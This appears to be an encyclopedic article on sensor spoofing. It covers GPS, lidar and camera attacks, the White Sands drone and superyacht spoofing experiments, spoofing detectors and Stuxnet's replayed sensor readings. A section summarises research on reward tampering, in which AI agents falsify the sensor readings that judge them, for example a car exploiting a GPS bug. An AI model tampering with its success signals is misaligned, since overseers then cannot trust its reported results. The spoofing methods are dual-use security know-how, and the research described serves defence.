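# Spoofing of sensors in deployed physical systems

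## How a sensor reading becomes a verdict, and where it can be falsified

Sensor spoofing means causing a sensor, or the software that reads it, to report a false value that looks valid. For example, a ship's navigation screen might show the vessel several miles inland, or a car might brake for an obstacle that is not there. Spoofing is part of computer security, although the attacker often never touches a computer. The false information travels as light, sound or radio waves, much as the true information does.

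People use sensor readings to judge whether a task has been done, as well as to steer machines. A reading used this way is a success signal. It can lead others to conclude, for example, that a factory kept to its emission limit or that a robot put the cup on the shelf. A judged agent is a person, firm or machine whose reward depends on such a signal, and it may find it easier to produce the signal than to do the task.

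### From the room to the payment

Suppose a landlord pays a heating contractor for every working day on which an office stays at 20 °C or above, as measured by a thermometer on the wall. The air warms a thermistor, a small piece of metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A circuit turns the resistance into a weak voltage, an amplifier enlarges it, and filters remove noise. A converter turns the result into a number, such as 20.4. Software compares the number with 20 and writes "met" in a log, and the landlord pays according to the log at the end of the month.

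Other sensors are built in much the same way. The survey *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists four main components of a modern sensor: a transducer, which turns the physical stimulus into an electrical signal; circuits that condition and digitise it; an interface that passes the number on; and a power supply.

Suppose a landlord wants a warm room but pays a contractor for a logged temperature reading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this gap between what is wanted and what is rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to increase a numerical reward. The designers intend one reward, but the agent receives an observed reward, which a function computes from an observation O = O(S; Θ). Here S is the state of the world, and the parameters Θ describe how the sensor relates to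 the world. The contractor can raise the reading by heating the room, which changes S, or by pushing Θ outside the range the landlord had in mind. The paper uses the word "tampering" only for the second method.

### Four places to falsify it

First, the contractor can change the temperature itself, but only near the sensor. With a desk lamp under the thermometer, the thermistor correctly reports that the air around it is at 21 °C. The instrument is working, and the error lies in inferring the temperature of the room from the air by the wall. Security researchers tend to leave this case out. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a study of attacks on temperature sensors, explicitly excludes an operator who alters the actual temperature around the sensor. Everitt and colleagues encounter the same problem with an agent that puts a picture in front of a camera. Inspecting the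 camera would reveal no fault, because it still shows whatever is in front of it.

A counterfeit signal acts on the sensor without changing the air it measures. Tu and colleagues showed how this can happen in a thermometer. Its wires pick up radio waves as an aerial does, and the amplifier's response to them contains a squared term. The square of a wave has a constant part (cos² ωt = ½ + ½ cos 2ωt), which adds a steady voltage that produces the same converter reading as a real temperature change of a few degrees. They used this effect to make an infant incubator heat its cabin to 38.5 °C or cool it to 29 °C without setting off its temperature alarms. Xiao and colleagues call such cases "cross-field", meaning that the signal comes from a kind of physics the sensor was not designed to measure. A signal may also be of the right kind but outside the intended range, like ultrasound that reaches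 a microphone built for audible sound.

Software can also misread a scene that the sensor has recorded accurately. Suppose the landlord replaces the electronic sensor with a camera pointed at an old dial thermometer, and an image program reads the needle. A strip of tape on the glass might make the program read 21 where any passer-by would read 17. The original software only compares a number with 20, so it is unlikely to make this mistake. A related trick is open to a contractor who notices that the software samples the room only at nine o'clock and heats the room only for that time. Everitt and colleagues would call that gaming, because the reading is accurate but the rule is poorly designed.

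Finally, he can leave the room, the sensor and the scene as they are and alter what comes after the sensor: the number on its way to the log, the threshold, the software, or the verdict "met". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, sorts reward tampering along similar lines. It lists four targets: the observation, the code that computes the reward, the machine register that holds the reward, and the human feedback from which a system may have learnt what counts as success. The feedback is a target only where the standard itself comes from training.

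### Spoofing and jamming

Jamming drowns out a signal, so the sensor reports nothing or loses track. According to *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), jamming keeps satellite navigation (GNSS) receivers, such as GPS units, from locking on to the satellites, while spoofing uses counterfeit satellite signals to make them compute a wrong position or time. Crews usually notice jamming at once because equipment drops out. Spoofing can take longer to notice, so EASA considers it the greater safety risk. The two can be hard to tell apart in the cockpit, because no alert distinguishes them and some of their side effects are similar.

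For an agent judged by a sensor, whether disabling the sensor works as well as forging its readings depends on how missing data is treated. If the office thermometer goes dead and the contract counts gaps in the log as failures, the contractor is paid nothing. But if the software fills each gap with the last valid value, disabling the thermometer on a warm afternoon works as well as forging a reading. In an intermediate case, a strong enough false signal can saturate the sensor, so that its output no longer follows the input at all (*Sensor Security*, 2022). A thermometer stuck at its maximum would satisfy a rule that requires only 20 °C or more, at least until someone noticed the constant reading in the log.

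### Outsiders and judged agents

Most of the security literature concerns outside attackers. In Xiao and colleagues' survey, the typical attacker has no physical access to the victim's sensor, may have studied an identical device beforehand, and must judge success from indirect signs such as indicator lights. The attacker usually wants a real-world effect, so the false value must get through many stages of processing. In another survey titled *SoK*, which covers attacks on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion (the merging of several sensors' data) and all the later software, and then changes what the vehicle does.

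The contractor needs only one reading above 20, and he has a key to the room, a good reason to stand beside the thermometer, and the whole winter to act. But he would be the obvious suspect if the fraud came to light, and the landlord chooses where the thermometer hangs. He may also need an accurate reading himself. If the same thermometer controls the boiler, a false high reading turns the heating down, and he no longer knows how cold his customers are. Everitt and colleagues make this point about machines, arguing that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, and loses that reason once the two use separate sensors.

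In their hypothetical example of a machine in the contractor's position, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. They say an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The car and the contractor with his lamp both meet these conditions. That doesn't show whether a given agent would find and use such an opening, and their diagrams of cause and effect can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.

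Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable agent rewarded according to a sensor reading would have reason to look for ways to falsify that reading. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a thought experiment in which a box displays a number, a camera reads it, and the agent's reward equals what the camera reads. At first, the agent's experience fits two explanations: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. Putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera tests which is right. After that test only the second explanation fits, and the agent would go on to maximise the number the camera sees. The argument depends on a handful of assumptions about the agent, which Cohen and colleagues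 consider plausible. It concerns capable learners in general, and experiments are needed to establish whether actual ones behave this way.

### Position, distance and label

A GPS receiver works out its position from arrival times. Each satellite, about 20,350 km up, broadcasts its location and the time t₁, as the US government's poster *How GPS Works* explains. The receiver notes the arrival time t₂ and multiplies the difference by the speed of light c, about 299,792 km per second, to get the distance. From a satellite straight overhead the signal takes some 68 thousandths of a second. Three distances would pin down a point near the Earth if the receiver's clock were perfect, but a clock error of one millionth of a second puts every distance out by about 300 m. Fortunately the error is the same for all satellites, as the surveyors' magazine GIM International points out in its *GPS*, so it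 adds only one unknown. That makes four unknowns, the three coordinates and the clock error b, and they need four equations, one for each satellite i:

c · (t₂ᵢ − t₁ᵢ) = dᵢ(x, y, z) + c · b

Here dᵢ is the true distance from the receiver to satellite i. Everything on the left-hand side, and the satellite positions on the right, arrives by radio. In a third survey titled *SoK*, on robotic vehicles, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) trace GPS spoofing to a lack of authentication, meaning the receiver has no proof that a signal came from a satellite. Stronger imitations can therefore displace the real signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. The attacker then changes the apparent distances or the contents of the messages, so the receiver solves its equations correctly but gets the wrong position. Its time can also be wrong, because b comes from the same equations.

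Lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, measures distance by timing the echo of its own light pulse. The pulse travels out and back, so the distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. An object 20 m away returns the pulse after about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. The scanner repeats this in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots from which other software picks out cars and pedestrians. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), the receiver in the basic design cannot distinguish its own echo from any other light that arrives in the listening window. Pulses from another source can therefore add points where there is nothing, or mask a real echo so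 that its point goes missing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) attributes the difficulty of recognising such an attack to its use of the sensor's own physical channel, without anyone touching the sensor or interfering with its digital data.

With a camera, most of the processing is interpretation. In an example from Seoul National University's *First Approaches for Image Classification*, a colour image 248 pixels wide and 400 high is stored as 248 × 400 × 3 = 297,600 whole numbers between 0 and 255. An image classifier puts these numbers through a function whose many weights it has learnt from labelled examples, and produces one score for each class. The softmax then turns the scores s into probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). Scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 each for hat and mug become 81, 11, 4 and 4 per cent, so the classifier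 labels the image "cat".

The probabilities always add up to one, so a picture of a lamp still gets probabilities for cat, dog, hat and mug, and sometimes one of them is high, even though none of the labels fits. The label also depends on hundreds of thousands of numbers at once, so many small changes that wouldn't matter to a human viewer can together shift the scores. A reward classifier, which looks at images and decides whether a robot has succeeded, can be a function of this kind with two labels, "done" and "not done".

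### What "how easily" consists of

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, offers a method for rating how feasible an attack is. It adds up points for the time the attack takes to develop and the expertise, product knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. In the example values that *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reproduces, a sum of up to 13 means high feasibility and 25 or more means very low. The contractor with the desk lamp scores 0, the easiest possible score, because he needs less than a day, a layman's skill, public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment.

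The scale also has large jumps. Development time counts 4 points for up to one month and 17 for up to six. As knowledge spreads among experts, time and expertise together can lower the sum by as much as 16 points. An attack that scored 20, in the "low" feasibility band, could drop to 4 and count as highly feasible even though the device is unchanged.

The standard has no separate entries for how exact the false value must be, how long it must last, or how likely the culprit is to be caught, though an agent being judged must consider all three. A more complete breakdown has six parts: access, knowledge, precision, duration, cost and risk of detection.

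An attacker's access depends on distance as well as permission. Xu and colleagues, for instance, distinguish between attacks that work from more than five metres away and those that need the attacker closer. An attacker's knowledge can range from none to a detailed understanding of the software. An outsider starts with less access and knowledge than a contractor.

Precision is harder to achieve. Zhang and colleagues rate an error's precision as low if the attacker cannot control its value and high if he controls it reliably. A reading of 35 °C in January would pass the contractor's threshold but alarm the landlord, so the attacker needs about 21 °C. Tu and colleagues faced the same problem and looked for interference that produced a stable offset, because a fluctuating one would have disturbed the thermometer without letting them control its reading. The false reading must also last long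 enough, which may mean one camera frame or a whole heating season. Zhang and colleagues give their top rating for continuity only to attacks that succeed in at least 90 per cent of frames.

Xu and colleagues sort attack equipment into three price bands: under $100, $100 to $1,000, and over $1,000. When a sensor reading is used to judge the attacker's own work, it is more useful to compare the cost of spoofing with the cost of doing the work honestly. A contractor gains from warming the sensor with a lamp only because heating the whole room costs more.

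To assess the risk of detection, Xu and colleagues ask whether the victim could notice the device or its signal, and whether the attacker must expose himself to use it. The landlord's best protection is to cross-check the reading against another source or against what is physically plausible. A second thermometer on the far wall would reveal the lamp within the hour. The gas meter would reveal it more slowly, because an office is unlikely to stay at 21 °C through January on half its usual fuel.

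## 2001 to 2013: GPS spoofing from a warning to a captured drone and a diverted yacht

In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a plan to phase out all its existing navigation aids for aircraft by 2010 and provide only GPS and systems that refine it. In 1997 a presidential commission listed the reliance on GPS alone among the most serious weaknesses it foresaw in the country's information infrastructure. In May 1998 the White House ordered the Department of Transportation to assess the risk.

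The US Department of Transportation released the Volpe Center's *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001) on 10 September 2001, more than three years after it was requested. According to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001), government security concerns had delayed publication for many months. The Volpe Center, the department's research institute, focused mostly on jamming and accidental interference and had few facts about spoofing. But it explained how a spoofing attack would work and why no defence was ready, and that explanation became the starting point for the experiments of the next twelve years.

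### Why civil GPS can be imitated

The specified minimum strength of a GPS signal at the ground is 10⁻¹⁶ watts, which the Volpe Center compares to the light of a 25-watt bulb 11,000 miles away. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than the electrical noise inside the receiver, so the receiver can find it only by searching for a pattern known in advance.

Each satellite therefore repeats a code of its own, a fixed pattern of 1,023 binary steps, a thousand times a second. The receiver generates the same pattern, slides it along the incoming noise and multiplies the two together:

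R(τ) = Σ x(t) · c(t − τ)

Here x is what the antenna picks up, c is the receiver's copy of the code, and τ is the delay the receiver is testing. At most delays the products cancel out, but at the right delay they add up to a sharp peak, which marks the signal's arrival time. Each step of the code lasts about a millionth of a second, during which the signal travels about 300 m.

The United States offered its civil GPS signal to everyone after Soviet forces shot down an off-course Korean airliner in 1983. The signal's full specification is public so that any manufacturer can make receivers. The Volpe Center called this openness both a benefit and a weakness, because the specification also shows a forger what a counterfeit signal should look like. The military signal uses a long encrypted code that an imitator cannot predict, but an attacker can still record the signal and rebroadcast it after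 a delay, a technique known as meaconing.

Once a receiver has found a peak, it stays on it by comparing slightly early and slightly late copies of the code and shifting towards whichever matches better. Pilots had long exploited similar tracking in radar with false echoes that first coincide with the true one and then move away, taking the radar's tracking with them. The Volpe Center described the same attack on GPS. If a counterfeit signal arrives in step with the real one and is a little stronger, the receiver follows the counterfeit. If the counterfeit then drifts, the measured distance drifts too. The victim would be "slowly walked off the desired path", and by the time anyone noticed, it might be too late to correct.

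How well spoofing worked against real equipment was mostly unknown. Government tests had spoofed some civil receivers, but the size of the resulting errors was not public, and the Volpe Center knew of no spoofing device in foreign hands. It judged spoofing harder and less likely than jamming, since a spoofer usually targets a single user. It was more pessimistic about defences. Edwin Key of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, had listed six in an internal memorandum. He thought the best was to measure the direction each signal came from, because genuine satellites are spread across the sky while a single spoofer transmits from one spot. No product used this method yet. An earlier Johns Hopkins University study had concluded that GPS could serve as an aircraft's only navigation system. The Volpe Center disagreed, partly because a counterfeit signal might cause position errors that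 nobody noticed.

### A portable spoofer, 2008

Seven years later, Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues found in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat* (2008) that civil receivers were as vulnerable as before. They had asked four makers of high-quality receivers about spoofing. All four knew of the problem but doubted that the threat was serious, and none had added even simple countermeasures. So the researchers built a spoofer to learn which parts of an attack were hard. The work took more than a year, according to *Researchers raise uncomfortable questions* (2008), an announcement from Virginia Tech, one of the two universities involved.

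Humphreys and colleagues divide attacks into three levels. The simplest uses a signal simulator, which manufacturers use to test receivers in the laboratory. A modern one could cost up to $400,000 but could be rented for less than $1,000 a week. As far as Humphreys and colleagues knew, every stand-alone civil receiver on the market was trivial to spoof this way. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory had done it in 2002. In *GPS Spoofing*, Schneier (2008) quotes a researcher who had done it at Los Alamos from 4,586 feet (about 1.4 km), with buildings and power lines in the way.

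A simulator's output is not synchronized with the real satellite signals, which is a major drawback for the attacker. The victim's receiver will probably lose track of the satellites for a while, as it would under jamming, or its clock will jump. Software that flagged any clock jump of more than 100 nanoseconds would catch many such attacks. Receivers did not have this check, though it would have cost almost nothing to add.

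The second level removes this drawback by using a portable receiver-spoofer, which listens to the genuine satellites, works out the time and its own position, and then produces counterfeits that match the real signals at a nearby target. Humphreys and colleagues built such a device. They estimated that a receiver with a good clock and good motion sensors could resist it for several hours, after which a patient attacker would succeed by keeping each false change in time and position within the instruments' normal drift. The yacht experiment later relied on the same idea.

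At the third level, an attacker uses several synchronised spoofers, one for each antenna on the target, which defeats even a receiver that measures the direction of arrival. Only cryptographic authentication, a digital signature in the satellite signal, would help against this. By early 2012 nobody had reported research on such an attack in the open literature. Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys thought this was because second-level attacks were enough, since no civil receiver they had tested in their Texas laboratory had resisted one. They ran those tests through cables or inside shielded enclosures, so the results show how receivers respond to a good counterfeit signal, but not how hard it is to deliver one through the air to a moving vehicle.

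In the 2008 paper, Humphreys and colleagues point out that a signal simulator is bulky and conspicuous, so an outsider would struggle to plant one beside somebody else's antenna, but that this hardly matters if the person in charge of the receiver is in on the fraud. Their example is a fishing skipper who spoofs his boat's own monitoring unit so that he can fish in forbidden waters. Like the contractor with the lamp, he has physical access to the sensor that monitors him. He doesn't need to hide the simulator from his crew, knows exactly where the antenna is, and can use the crudest of the three methods as long as nobody ashore checks the data for jumps.

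Humphreys (2010), in *Spoofing Civil GPS-Based Timing*, told a US government advisory board that the vast majority of GPS receivers in critical applications used the single, easily spoofed civil signal. Spoofing was also likely to get easier. In a later account, Humphreys recalled a warning from Logan Scott, an expert on signal authentication, that building a spoofer was hard, but people who could never have written one would be able to download it and run it on commercial hardware.

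### Iran's claim about a US drone, 2011

In late 2011, a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) surveillance drone disappeared over Iran and turned up a week later in Iranian hands, with only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it switch to an autopilot that used GPS to fly home. He said false GPS coordinates then led it to land in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan.

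Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the claim that a CIA drone was captured by spoofing "highly questionable". The drone should have been navigating by the encrypted military signal, which would be extremely difficult to counterfeit. Some experts suggested that if the drone's software switched to the civil signal whenever it lost the military one, an attacker could jam the military signal and spoof the civil one. That is possible, but outsiders could not check whether the software was designed that way. The light damage suggests that the drone came down gently, but does not show why.

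The story did raise a question that researchers could answer, namely whether anyone could take over a drone that flew on civil GPS.

### White Sands, June 2012

At the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the Texas group tried it at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. The target was a Hornet Mini, a small helicopter-like drone of a type that police forces used, about five feet long and ten pounds in weight. The university owned it and left it in the condition in which the maker had sold it. It hovered about 60 feet above a sandy basin, holding its position automatically, while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 m away. (The university's own announcement, University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), put the distance at about a kilometre.)

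The counterfeit signals took over the drone's receiver at once, and the operators then added a false velocity. This made the drone appear to be drifting from its assigned spot, so its software flew it the other way to compensate. Shepard and colleagues count a receiver as completely captured when the false signals are far enough from the true ones in time, or stronger by a large enough margin, that the two no longer interact. Until then, the genuine signals can still distort the receiver's measurements, and a suitably designed receiver can detect the distortion.

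The drone ignored the height that GPS reported and measured height with an altimeter, which the spoofer did not affect. Yet in the last three captures, a false GPS signal that the drone was climbing made it descend sharply. The drone's navigation software, a Kalman filter, predicts its current position from its last known position and speed, then corrects the prediction with new measurements. The altimeter supplied the height correction, but GPS supplied the vertical speed used in the prediction. The false speed therefore repeatedly raised the estimated height, and the altimeter readings corrected only part of the error. So a second sensor may not work as a cross-check if the software blends its readings with the false ones without checking whether the two agree.

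A human safety pilot stood by throughout because once the spoofer controls the reported position, the autopilot can no longer stabilise the drone and the spoofer's operator has to do so. The operator must know the drone's true position to within metres, in real time, and anticipate how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash and hard to steer it finely. They showed short-term control of a hovering drone in three dimensions. The Iranian account would require much more control, enough to fly a stolen aircraft to a chosen runway.

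They estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build an equally sophisticated spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated work, a task they considered orders of magnitude harder than building a jammer. A cheaper, off-the-shelf signal simulator would be enough to confuse a commercial drone, but not to take it over undetected. They recommended that civil drones over 18 pounds on non-recreational flights be required to withstand or detect four standard spoofing scenarios, a rule that would have exempted the ten-pound Hornet Mini.

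### The White Rose of Drachs, June 2013

A year later the group boarded the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65 m yacht, by invitation. The experiment took place in international waters about 30 miles off Italy, as the ship sailed from Monaco to Rhodes, according to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*. Two graduate students set up a briefcase-sized spoofer on the upper deck and pointed its signals at the ship's two GPS antennas. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, gives the full account.

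An attacker can usually divert a ship by altering one number, its apparent sideways distance from the planned line. To move the ship left, he makes the displayed position drift right, and the crew or the autopilot steers left until the display shows the ship back on its line. The display then reads zero, but the ship is off course by the amount of the false offset. This works even when the crew steers carefully. The yacht's captain had agreed to keep the displayed position within 200 m of the planned line, and he did so throughout.

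The attack had three stages. In the first, which was meant to be subtle, the false position drifted sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and the ship took about seven minutes to reach 200 m off its true line. In the second, which was meant to be obvious, the drift rose to 2 metres per second and carried the ship from 200 m to 700 m off the line in a little over four minutes. In the third, the attackers stopped increasing the offset, and the yacht sailed on parallel to its intended track.

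The yacht's wake curved, but the electronic chart on the bridge showed the crew a straight course. "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it," Humphreys told UT Austin News. No alarm sounded because the receivers had a full set of strong, consistent signals.

A ship doing 15 knots has to point a little under four degrees off its intended track to offset a sideways drift of half a metre per second. Crews make corrections of that size all the time for wind and current. In one of Bhatti and Humphreys's simulations, with a slower drift of 0.2 metres per second, the average heading shifted by a degree or two after the attack began, which they remark might not look unusual to a crew.

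The experimenters had advantages that an outside attacker would lack. Their spoofer was on board near the antennas, and a separate antenna shielded from the false signals showed them the ship's true position. The captain also knew that something was going on. The trial therefore mainly tested the ship's instruments, and an unsuspecting crew might have been less attentive or more puzzled. An attacker on another vessel would need to track the yacht by radar, which Bhatti and Humphreys consider easy because ships travel in straight legs that an observer can readily estimate. Drawing on the earlier drone work, they add that an attacker who keeps adjusting the false signals to the vehicle's response has more trouble staying hidden. Against a slow ship, the attacker can choose a gentle offset in advance and leave it running without adjustment.

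### A cross-check on position

Bhatti and Humphreys list seven ways for a ship to check its GPS, including the compass, the speed log (which measures speed through the water by sound), the echo sounder, and radar echoes from the coast compared with the chart. Many of these are unavailable far from shore. Coastal radar reaches about 20 km at best, and even within that range the echoes often match the chart so poorly that many crews do not compare them. Comparing radar with the positions that other ships broadcast over AIS, the ship-to-ship identification radio, is no better, because those positions usually also come from GPS and are easy to manipulate.

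Almost any ship can still use dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance covered at the measured speed and heading. The detector in the paper automates this with a Kalman filter, like the one on the drone but used for a different purpose. Every Tₛ seconds, the detector predicts the ship's position, allowing for drift due to wind and current, which it estimates as it goes along. It then compares the prediction with the GPS position. The difference, ν, is called the innovation and has an east-west and a north-south part.

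A 50 m surprise means little if predictions usually miss by 50 m, and a lot if they usually miss by 5 m. The detector therefore divides the square of the surprise by its normal variance. When the normal spread s is the same in both directions, this comes to

q = (ν₁² + ν₂²) / s²

If q exceeds a threshold λ, the alarm goes off. With no attack under way, q follows a known probability distribution, chi-squared with two degrees of freedom, for which the chance of exceeding λ is e^(−λ/2). The designer therefore sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms the crew will put up with. If M is the average time between false alarms, the chance per test must be Tₛ/M, and so

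λ = 2 ln(M / Tₛ)

If the crew will accept one false alarm a month and the detector tests every 250 seconds, it can raise one false alarm in about 10,400 tests, which gives λ ≈ 18.5. The alarm then sounds only when the surprise is about √18.5 ≈ 4.3 times its normal size. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but a crew that gets a false alarm every day will soon ignore real alarms.

The interval between tests also matters. If the detector tests very often, each new fix is only slightly off, and the filter absorbs the discrepancy into its estimate of the ocean current before it grows large enough to raise suspicion. If the detector tests rarely, the attacker may finish between two tests. Bhatti and Humphreys choose the interval that works best against the worst attack in a plausible range.

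They score the result using integrity risk, a measure from aviation. Here it is the probability that an attack takes the ship past an alert limit L before any test raises the alarm. The navigator sets L in advance as the distance off course beyond which the ship is in danger. Because the attacker does not know when the next test is due, the mean integrity risk is an average over all possible starting times for the attack. The calculation assumes that an attack occurs, so a risk of 0.9 means that nine in ten attacks would succeed unnoticed, regardless of how often attacks are attempted.

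### How often the check would fail

The yacht analysis used an alert limit of 200 m, as though the ship were entering a harbour between underwater hazards, and assumed false drifts of 0.5 to 2 metres per second. Even at the best interval, about 250 seconds, the mean integrity risk was 0.8956.

At 0.5 metres per second, the ship reaches 200 m in about seven minutes, so the detector gets one test, or at most two. If the paper's general figures for currents and receiver noise apply, predictions over 250 seconds normally miss by just under 40 m in each direction, and the alarm threshold is 4.3 times that, or about 160 m. The false drift adds at most 125 m between tests, so the total usually stays below the threshold, though random errors will sometimes push it over. At 2 metres per second, the same 250 seconds would produce a discrepancy of 500 m, which no realistic current could explain. Such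 an attack can still escape detection because it covers the 200 m in about 100 seconds, often before any test takes place.

The recorded data fit these expectations. After the voyage, Bhatti and Humphreys ran the detector on the ship's log with five different timings for the first test. In the slow stage, none of the five raised the alarm before the ship was 200 m off its line. In the fast stage, for which they had widened the limit to 700 m, four of the five raised it before the ship reached that limit. That stage lasted barely longer than one test interval, so the result depended heavily on when the test fell. All five timings use one recording of one voyage, so they count as one trial, which is thin evidence on its own. The yacht's speed log was also not working, so they had to assume a constant 15 knots. The broader claim rests on the theory and on simulations that agreed well with it.

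The integrity risk depends on the alert limit. For the modelled attacks on general navigation, with false drifts from 0.1 to 1 metre per second, the worst-case mean integrity risk stays above 0.9 for any limit up to 400 m. With a limit of 3 km it falls to about 0.67, and the best interval between tests lengthens to about 100 minutes. At 1 metre per second, the ship drifts 3 km in 50 minutes, so about half the time no test falls within the attack. With limits of 7 km or more, the risk is close to zero.

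Spoofing is easier to detect over longer distances because real and false drift accumulate differently. In the paper's model, drift from wind and current stays correlated for about 200 seconds, so it partly cancels out and the resulting displacement grows roughly with the square root of time. The displacement from a constant false drift grows in proportion to time. A false drift of 0.5 metres per second produces about three times the normal error over 250 seconds and about ten times over 100 minutes. However, a tidal stream can run in the same direction for hours. A detector that has to tolerate such streams would need a wider margin, so an attacker in those waters could cause a larger deviation than the 7 km figure suggests.

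### Why a fault detector misses a fraud

The yacht's crew had no independent measurement of the current. Navigators calculate the current by comparing dead reckoning with a position fix, which nearly always comes from GPS. When spoofing shifts the GPS position sideways, the calculation gives a sideways current, and every instrument on the bridge is consistent with it. The calculated current can't reveal the spoofing because it depends on the spoofed position.

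A similar accident had already happened at sea without an attacker. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, neither the crew nor the autopilot detected the change, and the ship drifted 31 km off course. The officers misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. A few minutes after a lookout reported blue and white water, the ship ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board. According to the Volpe Center, the ship had a working receiver for Loran-C, an older radio navigation system, but nobody had turned it on.

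The industry responded with clearer warnings of lost signals and with spare GPS receivers. Both are sensible remedies for faults, but as Bhatti and Humphreys put it, "fraud is different from faults". In a spoofing attack the signal is never lost, and the spare receiver agrees with the main one because both receive the same counterfeit signals.

The same distinction explains why spoofing can defeat a check in many aviation receivers. When a receiver has signals from more than the four satellites it needs, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring tests whether all the distances fit a single point. This works well when one satellite is faulty, because its distance disagrees with the rest. The Volpe Center thought the check might help against certain forms of spoofing. But the Texas spoofer generated consistent false signals for up to 14 satellites at once. If a receiver is tracking only false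 signals like these, their distances all fit a single point, so the check passes even though the position is wrong.

Unlike a broken cable, an attacker can study the detector and will choose the false signal it is least likely to notice. Tuning a detector to one shape of attack therefore encourages the attacker to use another. Bhatti and Humphreys describe this as a zero-sum game and looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing. They did not find one, and whether one exists remains open. They settled for a test that makes no assumption about the attack's shape and penalises every departure from the expected motion. This makes the detector robust, but another test might outperform it against a particular attack.

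The yacht's detector also assumes that the compass and speed log are trustworthy. This is reasonable when the attack comes from outside, but not when a skipper falsifies his own track to hide fishing in forbidden waters, because he controls all the instruments. To check his reported track, an authority ashore would need evidence he can't tamper with, such as a satellite image or a sighting from a patrol aircraft. He also only has to appear on the right side of a boundary. If he fishes only a few hundred metres beyond it, the position error he has to fake is in the range where the yacht's detector nearly always failed.

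Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector based on a ship's usual instruments could catch a subtle attack in time. Checking radar properly against charted coastlines and buoys would help considerably where any are within range. Otherwise they would add a check in the receiver itself. They prefer using two antennas to detect that all the signals come from the same direction, as Key had suggested earlier. Ships can accommodate the extra bulk and cost more easily than phones or small drones. They expect such methods to take years to spread. When they wrote, nothing was available off the shelf, and nobody had confirmed a malicious attack of this kind. From 2016, mass interference with satellite navigation made false positions a routine hazard, and signed satellite signals began to offer a partial remedy.

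## 2009 to 2013: Replayed and calculated readings in plants and power grids

An attacker who gets into the computers behind the sensors can replace the readings on their way to the screen instead of sending the sensors a false signal. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010, and analysts needed more than three years to work out what it did to the plant's readings.

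### A recording in place of the sensors

Natanz enriched uranium gas in centrifuges, machines with fast-spinning rotors that broke often. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains how Iran's engineers worked around these breakdowns. They grouped the centrifuges into cascades of 164 and gave each centrifuge valves that isolated it when it malfunctioned. Isolating several neighbours raises the gas pressure in the rest, which strains their rotors, so the engineers added exhaust valves that opened when a pressure sensor read too high.

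An early version of Stuxnet, submitted to a malware-scanning service in 2007, attacked the cascade's protection system. It was written to close valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not leave, while the exhaust valves stayed shut.

Before closing any valves, the software recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds. It then played the recording in a loop to the plant's control program, which passed the values to the control-room screens and alarm software. The control program kept running as usual, but its commands no longer had an effect. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the software first waited for the plant to settle into steady operation, which could take about a month, so that it would record an uneventful moment.

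An attacker who invents readings has to make them consistent with one another and with the physics of the plant. Recorded readings are already consistent because they were taken from the real plant at the same time, so the attacker needs no model of the process. But a looped recording can be detected. McDonald and colleagues found that the attack could wait up to about two hours for the pressure to change, long enough to repeat the 21-second loop more than 300 times. A program that looked for exact repeats could have noticed, since noisy sensors are unlikely to produce the same 21 seconds of readings twice. A recording also doesn't respond to changes in the plant, so an operator who adjusted something would have seen no effect in the readings, though operators have little reason to adjust a protection system on a normal day.

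Stuxnet had to handle the exhaust valves separately because they had their own small pressure controllers. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that it changed the calibration of the controllers' sensors, the rule that converts an electrical signal into a pressure. The controllers would then have read any pressure as normal and left the valves shut.

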